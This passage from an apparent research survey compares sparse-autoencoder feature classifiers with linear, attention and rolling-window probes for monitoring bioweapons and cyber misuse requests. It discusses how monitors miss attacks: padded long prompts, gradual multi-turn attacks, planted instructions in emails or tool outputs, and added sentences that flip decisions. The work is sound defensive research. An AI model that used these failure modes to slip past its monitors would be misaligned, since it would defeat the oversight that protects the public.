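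This result is weak evidence about detection, although it looks strong. The description of the reply is an input to D, so two kinds of reply will get different scores even if the features are identical. Something like this seems to have happened. Only 53 of the prompts were harmless or dual-use, so the 59 answered prompts must include at least six near-hazardous ones. Yet D had a standard deviation of just 0.001 across all 59, which would be odd if the features had responded differently to harmless and hazardous biology.

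Calibration is another weakness. According to the paper's abstract, the Gemma 4 result was calibrated on the same sample, but the results table lists a preset version of T. For an older Gemma 2 model, D was higher on near-hazardous prompts than on harmless ones when DeLeeuw fitted T to the 75 prompts, but lower when T came from prompts with a different style of wording.

A more informative follow-up study on Gemma 2 used 100 prompts at each level of risk and measured how often hazard features were active when the model refused.

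| Prompts | Refusals | Refusals with hazard features active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Dual-use biology | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Near-hazardous biology | 67 | 39 (58%) |

The hazard features were active in a larger share of refusals on dual-use prompts than on near-hazardous ones. The refusal features tracked danger no better. They were active during 82 of the model's 84 answers to harmless prompts, and DeLeeuw suggests that they may be detecting biology in general. DeLeeuw selected all these features by statistics alone, and on inspection many of the top ones responded to general technical or policy vocabulary. A more careful selection might work better, but these results show that a feature with a promising label can easily respond to the subject of a prompt rather than its risk.

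### Hazardous proteins and DNA

Researchers have also tried features on models that work with biological molecules. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts how they fold. They then trained logistic regressions to tell hazardous proteins, such as toxins, from harmless ones of similar length. The main dataset had 275 pairs.

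Related proteins have similar structures, so a classifier can score well by recognising a family it saw in training. To prevent this, Yu and Olson grouped proteins by similarity and put each group entirely in either the training data or the test data. With this split, features from the twelfth of RFdiffusion3's 18 blocks (roughly equivalent to layers) reached an AUROC of 0.817, which was 0.054 higher than raw activations. With an ordinary random split, the features reached 0.877, which was 0.014 higher than raw activations.

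The gain of 0.054 is the largest in seven comparisons that kept protein families apart, across models, blocks and datasets. Features scored higher than raw activations in four and lower in three. At the block with the largest gain, scores varied widely across the five test folds, with standard deviations of 0.102 for features and 0.136 for raw activations. Both classifiers were tested on the same folds, so the difference between them may vary less than those standard deviations suggest, but the study is too small to tell.

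DTVF, a specialised classifier for protein sequences, has a published AUROC of 0.92, but on a different and larger benchmark, and Yu and Olson warn against a direct comparison. Their method adds the ability to locate the part of a protein that triggered a feature.

There is less evidence from DNA. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect antibiotic-resistance genes from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. A simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that learned how much weight to give each position reached 0.977. Some features were more active on genes for resistance to one class of antibiotics, but the team judged features less consistent than probes overall. The comparison favoured the probes because they were trained on the target data, while the features came from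 a general dictionary.

Both studies suggest that models represent hazardous biology in a form that a simple classifier can use. Neither involves a person asking for help, so they offer no evidence on whether features can separate a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's.

### Missing measurements

No published study appears to report how many bioweapons requests a feature classifier catches at a false positive rate low enough for a public service. AUROC cannot supply that number, but a simple model gives an idea of what to expect. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, recall at a false positive rate F is

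R = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the two scores on translated requests, this gives:

| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (raw activations) | 30% | 10% |
| 0.96 (features) | 56% | 27% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true figures could be much better or worse. Still, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 can miss most attacks at a realistic threshold.

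Researchers have tested linear probes under stricter conditions than feature classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how probes perform on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests at its 0.1% refusal rate. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) takes its harmful biology test cases from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards. Feature classifiers for bioweapons requests have no comparable published results.

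Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless requests, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 harmless requests, and showing that it is below nine in a million takes more than 300,000. Many of these requests should be real questions from biologists, since those are the most likely to cause false alarms.

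Newer biological datasets are much smaller. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a text classifier that was trained on 300 harmful and 300 harmless protein-design prompts and separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The prompts all came from one protein database, so this is a narrower task than screening whatever users write.

*RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, compares how models refuse biology requests, and its prompts would be a better test of whether features track danger. The 141 prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group the task stays the same and only the risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use, so a classifier that only recognises biology would give all three similar scores. The set is too small to measure rare false alarms. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 94 benign and borderline prompts, its true false-alarm rate could be as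 high as 3%.

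## Do features beat ordinary linear probes?

Features usually do not beat linear probes. In most published comparisons outside biology, a linear probe on raw activations matches or beats a feature classifier, especially when the test requests differ from the training ones. Features have done better in some settings, mainly when the classifier could pool them over a whole request and the probe read only the last token. In the bioweapons experiment, features did better than the probe on translated requests and slightly worse on human-written ones.

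### Why a few features might generalise better

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a classifier can learn from its training data. Noise is a coincidental pattern that fails even on new examples from the same source. A spurious correlation holds throughout the source but fails elsewhere. The true signal holds everywhere. More data from the same source removes noise, because coincidences average out, but it doesn't remove spurious correlations. If the harmful requests all came from a generator that often uses bullet points, adding more of them would only strengthen the link between bullet points and harm.

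A linear probe has thousands of weights and can combine them to fit faint patterns in tone or formatting. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier with only a few features to be less able to do this. They assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each concept had its own feature or small cluster of features. A classifier limited to 20 features should then use the ones for those concepts. They thought the linear probe might still do better on familiar data, since training fits it directly to the labels, but they hoped the feature classifier would do better on unfamiliar data.

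### New jailbreaks and new languages

The Google DeepMind team tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as role-play. It also made some requests harmless but kept their alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A classifier that looked only for alarming words would therefore make mistakes in training.

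The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other collections. It included two jailbreaks absent from training and two new ways of making a request harmless, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. On this set the linear probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999, almost the same as on familiar data. The best single feature could not separate even the training examples well. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on familiar test requests but, contrary to the team's hopes, did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap.

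The test was somewhat unfair to features. The team had used features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless collections, and removing those differences before training helped the linear probe too, though the team thinks simpler methods could have found them. The linear probe also scored nearly perfectly, which left features almost no room to beat it.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage from feature classifiers across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B. Someone choosing a monitor would try several methods and keep whichever did best on validation data, so the team tested whether adding feature classifiers to the options raised the final test score. The other options were five ordinary methods on raw activations, including logistic regression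 and a small neural network.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose a feature classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Features did no better when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class as rare as 5%. When the team corrupted the labels or shifted the test data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared a feature classifier directly with logistic regression. The feature classifier did worse on average in both conditions.

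One of the eight shifted datasets shows how a feature can fail. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the sentences into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired less strongly in every other language tested than in English. Its automatically written description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

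Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether spurious features caused the drop in performance under distribution shift. They had a language model rank a classifier's eight features by relevance to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. On two datasets, keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. On a third, all eight features seemed necessary. The larger problem was that relevant features stopped working on the new data.

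This seems to conflict with the bioweapons result, where features worked well on translated text, and with the Claude 3 Sonnet features that responded to pictures as well as text. Some features probably respond to a concept across languages, while others respond to a phrase in one language. Developers can't tell which kind a feature is from a label based on English examples, so they need to test a monitor's features in every language its users write.

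### One token or many

Most of the 113 comparisons used only the last token of each text, so the features could not be max-pooled across tokens. In the bioweapons experiment, Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the features and the linear probe's raw activations over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this puts the probe at a disadvantage, because max-pooling does not suit raw activations.

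They built a stronger alternative, the attention probe, which learns how much each token should count. If x_t is the activation at token t, the probe computes

a_t = e^(q·x_t) / Σ_j e^(q·x_j)

s = Σ_t a_t (v·x_t)

Training sets two vectors, q and v. q determines each token's share of attention, a_t, and v determines the score the token contributes. Suppose a request has ten tokens, one of them dangerous. The dangerous token has q·x = 4 and v·x = 3, and each of the others has 0 and −1. The dangerous token then gets 86% of the attention, and the request scores about 2.4. A plain average of the token scores would be −0.6, which would hide the danger. The probe needs no dictionary and takes only about twice as much computation per token as a linear probe.

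Feature classifiers that read only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the features across all tokens raised this to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets, but the competing probes still read only the last token. When the comparison included attention probes, which also read the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent benefit of features came from reading the whole text.

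OpenAI's results were more favourable. Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooled features from their GPT-4o dictionary beat last-token linear probes at detecting harassment and violence. They did not compare the features with attention probes, so part of the gain may again come from pooling. Max-pooling raw activations did not help, which confirms that features suit max-pooling better, but a linear probe with a learned weighting of tokens might have done just as well.

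Tillman and Mossing's test on film reviews gave the opposite result. With few training examples, max-pooled features were worse than a last-token linear probe at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but a version that applied the encoder only at the last token was competitive with the probe. Tillman and Mossing think the model encodes a review's sentiment mainly at the end, so pooling mostly adds noise from earlier tokens. The same may be true of harmful intent in Gemma, where Smith and colleagues found that pooling helped only a little.

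Pooling should therefore matter most when the relevant content is scattered, or sits in the middle of a long document that nothing prompts the model to summarise. A developer can supply such a prompt by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and applying a linear probe to the last token. This method, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing, needed fewer labelled examples than the other methods and roughly matched max-pooled features when examples were plentiful. Combining it with max-pooled features added little.

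Prompted probing requires the model to process every passage a second time, which could take a lot of compute on a busy service. Tillman and Mossing recommend it when that compute is available. They recommend feature classifiers for a developer who can train a dictionary but can't run the extra passes. For a developer who can do neither, they suggest a plain linear probe and more training data.

They also trained classifiers on English passages and tested them on other languages, and did the same across conversation formats. With two categories of content, this made four shifts, and in two of them max-pooled features generalised worse than a last-token linear probe with the same score on familiar data. The change of language caused most of the problems. But features often scored higher than the probe on familiar data, so a feature classifier could lose more under shift and still match the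 probe. The test set was also small, with 149 harassing passages and 373 others, so an AUROC of 0.95 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.025.

### Attacks from unfamiliar datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested classifiers under a harsher shift. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, then held out each of the resulting 17 in turn, training on the other 16 and testing on the one held out. Each test therefore combined a new format, a new style and often a new kind of attack.

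When Fomin split the prompts at random instead, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. On the left-out datasets, the probe had 0.912 and the feature classifier had 0.838. A small neural network on the raw activations had 0.841, barely better than the feature classifier, so using a more flexible classifier did not protect against the shift.

The comparison is limited because both classifiers read only the last token of the user's message, so features could not benefit from pooling. The linear probe used the model's final layer, while the features came from four layers earlier, the deepest layer with a public dictionary. This difference in layers does not explain the accuracy gap, because a linear probe on the features' layer was 82.3% accurate, slightly better than the 81.8% at the final layer.

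The ranking also depended on the model. These are accuracies on the left-out datasets:

| Model | Linear probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, one dataset accounts for about 70% of the feature classifier's deficit against the linear probe. It has 15,000 prompts, nearly all with malicious instructions planted in emails, code or tables. The linear probe classified 63.1% of them correctly and the feature classifier 26.1%. Without this dataset, overall accuracy would be about 85.0% for the probe and 82.5% for the feature classifier. The feature classifier was ahead on 9 of the 17 datasets. Results on the planted instructions also depended heavily on the layer. A linear probe got 59.9% of them right at layer 27 and 14.2% at layer 25.

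Features may have beaten the linear probe on Gemma partly because of the probe's threshold. Gemma's probe had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama's (0.920 versus 0.912), but its accuracy was more than 13 points lower. It evidently ranked prompts well, but its threshold for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones was wrong, and a better one might remove much of the features' lead. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem in probes for harmful requests, whose thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another.

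Either method can do much better than the other on a particular kind of attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, features caught every attack in a dataset of instructions planted in tool responses, while a linear probe on the same layer caught 28.7%. On the smaller Llama, both methods caught nearly all of these attacks. A developer therefore can't safely assume that the method that works better on one model or attack will also work better on another.

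### What the dictionary loses

Smith and colleagues measured how much an autoencoder's reconstruction error hurts a monitor by training one linear probe on the activations and another on their reconstructions. Both probes could use all of their input, so any difference came from information the autoencoder had lost. On familiar test data, AUROC was about 0.002 lower with the reconstructions. On shifted data, it was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with one trained further on chat data. For a probe that starts at 0.999, the drops on shifted data would raise the number of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in 1,000 to between 40 and 50.

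The usual check on a dictionary can miss such losses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a few enormous values in a model's activations can put nearly all the variance along one direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction almost exactly and earn an excellent score while doing poorly on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then approximately

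unexplained share of the rest = total unexplained share / (1 − w)

In the study's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, w was about 0.999. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining 1 − w share unexplained, and most differences between requests would appear in that share.

Even a perfect reconstruction can come from the wrong features. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the job of a general one. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give the example of a feature for words starting with S that comes to cover only some of them, because a narrower feature handles the rest. Training rewards this. Suppose a model represents "pathogen" by a direction g and "anthrax" by a direction h, both of length 1 and at right angles. Text about anthrax then has the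 activation g + h, and the autoencoder can encode it in two ways:

- with separate features for g and h, each with a value of 1, at a sparsity charge of 2λ
- with a single feature whose direction is (g + h)/√2 and whose value is √2, at a charge of about 1.41λ.

A sparse autoencoder can represent anthrax with a general pathogen feature and an anthrax feature, or with a single anthrax feature that also includes the general pathogen direction. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. TopK training also favors the second option, because it uses one of the limited number of active features instead of two. The general pathogen feature then activates on other pathogens but not on anthrax.

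Absorption does not harm a classifier until the data shift. For example, a classifier trained on requests that mention plague and cholera might learn to give weight to the general pathogen feature. That feature does not fire on a request about anthrax because the anthrax feature has absorbed it, and the anthrax feature has no weight because it never appeared in training. A linear probe that has learned the general pathogen direction still responds, since that direction is present in the activation. This simplified case shows how features can match a linear probe on familiar requests and fall behind on new ones.

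Wording can also change which features fire. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained feature classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts for two small models. They then added irrelevant sentences to the test prompts, wrapped them in new formats or made small edits, while keeping the underlying request the same. Across 27 public dictionaries, the added sentences and new formats disturbed the features more than the small edits did.

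The classifiers' AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions flipped. The two classifiers gave weight to 415 and 862 features, but when Mei and Ma restored about 20 features per prompt to their original values, around 72% of the errors disappeared. A classifier with a good AUROC can therefore still change its decision when someone adds a heading. The test does not show whether linear probes would have been more stable.

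Smith and colleagues suggest another reason for the poor transfer, one that better reconstruction would not fix. A dictionary represents formatting and tone as readily as danger. A classifier limited to a few features uses the most predictive ones, which in a flawed training set may well be features for formatting. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 28% of the top features on Llama-3.1-8B depended on particular datasets in this way.

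### Attempts to repair the dictionary

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of sparse autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better as inputs to classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues changed the training text instead. They replaced 30% of the tokens at random with an ellipsis before the language model processed the text. This breaks up words that usually appear together, which reduces the training benefit of a specific feature absorbing a general one. At the sparsest setting, with 20 active features per token, absorption fell in both models they tried. On the eight shifted datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used, average AUROC rose by 1.48% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, but linear probes on raw activations still did better.

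The study of massive activations proposes removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder, then adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested, because one direction dominates less in those models.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that sparse methods should in principle beat linear probes, because under superposition no linear rule can cleanly separate each concept from the others. They estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

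To find out why autoencoders fall short, one study used artificial data whose true concepts were known. It trained each method on some combinations of concepts and tested it on others. Misuse monitors face a similar problem, since a new threat may combine familiar subjects in an unfamiliar way. A method called FISTA, which searches for the best sparse code for each input separately, was right about 97% of the time on new combinations when it had the true dictionary of concept directions. With a dictionary learned by an autoencoder, it did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. The main fault was therefore in the learned dictionary, whose directions were wrong.

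An older dictionary-learning method worked better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% on new combinations, against 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it fell behind the probe, and a language model presumably has far more. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.79%, the linear probe 95.62% and the autoencoder features 94.63%. Those tests involved no shift, so the main claim remains untested on real text. The method also solves a small optimisation problem for every input, which would make it slower on live traffic than an ordinary encoder.

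### Linear probes learn surface patterns too

The 0.999 score in Google DeepMind's test could inspire too much confidence in linear probes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on last-token activations from seven models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with Alpaca. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

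To see what the probes had learned, the team rewrote harmful prompts so that only the dangerous content changed. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When the team also changed the phrasing of the harmless versions from two collections, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had evidently learned to associate a style of instruction with harm. They also relied on alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

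*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports somewhat better results. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the words. On an independent set, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Differences in training data probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Smith and colleagues had removed formatting differences, and their training set included jailbroken requests and harmless requests full of alarming words. Wang and colleagues paired one harmful collection with one harmless collection, as is common, so a probe could tell the two apart by style alone. The measures differ too. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a probe can rank unfamiliar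 prompts fairly well while placing nearly all of them on the wrong side of that threshold.

The choice between features and raw activations may matter less than the training examples a developer collects. A bioweapons monitor needs many harmless questions about pathogens, written in the same style as the harmful ones. A few thousand of these would probably improve either kind of classifier by more than the few points that separate the two in most comparisons.

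### Google DeepMind's change of course

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They said their own probing results were disheartening but not enough to justify the move. Other groups had also found that features did no better than simpler methods at removing knowledge from models or steering their behaviour. The team argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they outperform other methods, and it suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

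The team still considered features useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models and for finding flaws in datasets, and several of the same researchers published the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later in 2025. The team was unsure what its negative result meant. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help a small classifier. Or the concepts may exist in the model but current dictionaries capture them badly, which better training could fix.

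Later work has mostly pursued the second possibility. Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the way autoencoders learn their dictionaries but defend the idea of sparse features. Narayanaswamy and colleagues blame a training objective that rewards shortcuts. A month after the announcement, Tillman and Mossing reported better results for features than Google DeepMind had, but agreed that max-pooled features can generalise poorly. None of these studies shows features reliably beating a strong linear probe on real requests under distribution shift.

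A company that already has a good sparse-autoencoder dictionary can fit a feature classifier and an attention probe to the same labelled requests in an afternoon, then compare them on requests from sources not used to train either one. Accuracy alone is a weak reason to train a dictionary from scratch.

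## What is used against cyber misuse, and how do text classifiers compare?

No published study appears to have tested a feature classifier on requests for help with cyberattacks. The companies that describe their cyber monitors in any detail use probes on raw activations, text classifiers or both. Google DeepMind gives the fullest account in its study of probes for Gemini, and several problems it encountered would also affect feature classifiers.

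### Why attack and defence are hard to tell apart

Penetration testers use the same techniques as intruders, so their requests contain the same words and code. According to SecurityBrief UK, Claude Fable 5's classifiers block activities deemed high-risk, including penetration testing, credential attacks and lateral movement (moving between machines on the same network). Anthropic acknowledged that security professionals routinely do much of this work, but said it was restricting these activities until it had stronger controls for limiting access to trusted users.

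Because a classifier can't establish who is asking, Anthropic checks some customers separately. Applicants to its Cyber Verification Program describe their organisation and security work, and attest to their security controls. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can also apply, but only for access to defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the self-service application cannot unlock activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

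Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cyber requests also share some traits with general coding requests, which are far more common. Even a low false positive rate on coding requests can therefore produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

A feature that tracks the subject of a request would not distinguish attackers from defenders. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one from the small model GPT-2 with the automatic label "terms related to cyber attacks and cybersecurity", which would presumably fire for both groups. Dictionaries for larger models have more specific features, but nobody has shown that these separate the two groups.

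### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for offensive cyber help sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from the layer halfway through the model. The training set had only 3,175 examples, none very long. For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

Security experts supplied harmless examples that are easy to mistake for attacks. Some ask how a famous breach happened, such as the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Others ask for code to be checked for vulnerabilities, or come from learners on security training platforms. In a gradual attack, someone starts with innocent questions and works up to malicious ones, so the team also generated conversations that resemble this pattern but never turn malicious. Without such examples in training,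 a probe could treat any security vocabulary as a sign of an attack.

To test long inputs, the team padded short requests with code from public repositories until the prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

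The team compared monitors by a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the error rate on test set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard harmless examples. A false alarm on an ordinary request thus counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. It also counts 25 times as much as a false alarm on a security question, so the measure is fairly tolerant of monitors that get in the way of security staff.

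### Long inputs

A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. A harmful request that takes up 20 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one part in 45,000 to the average.

The attention probe in the study still missed 87.9% of long attacks, although attention probes ought to do better. The earlier example shows why. One dangerous token among ten received 86% of the attention, and the request scored about 2.4. With 900,000 harmless tokens of the same kind around it, the dangerous token would receive 0.006% of the attention, and the request would score −1.0, the same as without that token.

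Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax to prevent this dilution. It computes

s = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

where y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each v_h is a learned vector, called a head. Each head takes its highest value over all tokens, and the probe adds these values together. In the example, the dangerous token would contribute 3 to the score however long the prompt was. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks.

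The drawback is a high rate of false alarms. The same probe flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% of short coding requests. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, at least one is quite likely to score high by accident, and the maximum depends only on the highest score. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

The team's preferred design averages over a short window before it takes the maximum. For the window of w tokens ending at token t, it computes

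v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, summing from j = t − w + 1 to t

s = max_t v̄_t

where α_j is the attention weight of token j, v_j is its score and w is normally 10. A dangerous passage only has to stand out from its immediate neighbours, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. In the example, the window around the dangerous token scores 2.4 at any prompt length. Suppose a harmless token also scores 3 by accident but attracts no more attention than its neighbours, which each score −1. Its window then scores −0.6, whereas MultiMax would treat it just like the dangerous token. The rolling-window probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

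An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short examples.

The team also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones that resemble MultiMax. The final design was about as accurate as the rolling-window probe. None of these designs did clearly better than an ordinary attention probe on public datasets with no shift in length, so their advantage seems to be mainly in handling long inputs.

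### Error rates

These are the main results for some of the monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Flash Lite serve as text classifiers, prompted to judge each request.

| Monitor | Coding requests flagged | Security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
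| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
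| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The weighted error also includes three sets without a column here: harmless multi-turn conversations about security, known jailbreaks and automated red-teaming prompts.

Flash and Pro have the lowest weighted errors in the main results, despite the claim in the study's text that one of its probes outperformed all the language models. The margins are small and the uncertainty is wide. The ranking also depends on how much a missed attack counts. Under an earlier weighting, in which misses counted a fifth as much, the rolling-window probe had an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%.

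All of these monitors would flag enough harmless requests for security staff to notice. The rolling-window probe flagged about one in 15 harmless security questions, and Flash flagged about one in seven. On harmless multi-turn conversations, the rates were 11.5% for the probe and 19.7% for Flash. These figures are rough because the test sets appear to be small. The reported percentages are consistent with about 149 single questions and 61 conversations, so one more false alarm on a conversation would raise the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

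The false positive rate on coding requests is a bigger obstacle for a service with heavy traffic. At a rate of 0.7%, the rolling-window probe would wrongly flag 70,000 of every 10 million coding requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set a limit of 0.1%, but for general conversations rather than code.

Multi-turn attacks are the probes' clearest weakness compared with the large text classifiers. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of them, twice as many as Flash did. Its training set had only 41 such attacks, so training on more might narrow the gap.

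Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, drawing on the study's findings. The deployed probes may have different error rates from the research ones.

### Cascades

A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so running one takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for Flash to judge the request. But the two work best together. In the two-threshold cascade described earlier, the probe passes requests that score τ₁ or lower, flags those that score τ₂ or higher, and leaves the rest to Flash.

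The probe uses almost no compute, so the cascade needs roughly the compute of running the language model on every request, multiplied by the share of requests in the middle band.

Moving the thresholds trades cost against error. To find the best settings, Kramár and colleagues sorted requests by probe score and started from a system that sends all of them to the language model. The probe can then take over requests from both ends of the list, passing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. If it passes the k lowest, the total error changes by

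L(k) = Σ (error if the probe passes request i − error if the language model judges it), summing over the k lowest-scoring requests

A similar sum, R(k), covers the k highest. The two ends don't affect each other, so the team could repeatedly assign requests to the probe from whichever end added less error per language-model call saved. Sometimes this reduced the error, because the probe was right about requests that the language model got wrong.

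A cascade of the rolling-window probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Results got worse when the cascade sent the language model more requests than it did at the best setting. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The exact savings are uncertain. A fiftieth of the cost would mean that about 2% of requests reach the language model, if those requests are of average length. But for the setting with the lowest error, the study reports the share as 8% in one place and 3% in another. The team also drew its cost curves from the test data, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it would on new requests.

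*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* proposes the same arrangement for a broader task, finding conversations that might lead to serious harm. Its probes performed about as well as medium-sized language model monitors with about a millionth of the compute.

A cascade can fix only some of the probe's errors, because an attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model. The probe therefore has to be very reliable at low scores, and AUROC and average accuracy do not measure this reliability directly.

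### What this means for features

The Gemini study did not test features, so it can't show whether they would do better or worse than raw activations on cyber requests. But its rolling-window probe is a stronger baseline than the simple linear probe used in most feature studies. The averaging linear probe had more than twice the weighted error of the rolling-window probe, so a feature classifier that beats only a linear probe may still be worse than what Google could already build.

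The results on pooling carry over more directly. With max-pooling, a feature classifier computes

s = b + Σ_i w_i max_j x_ij

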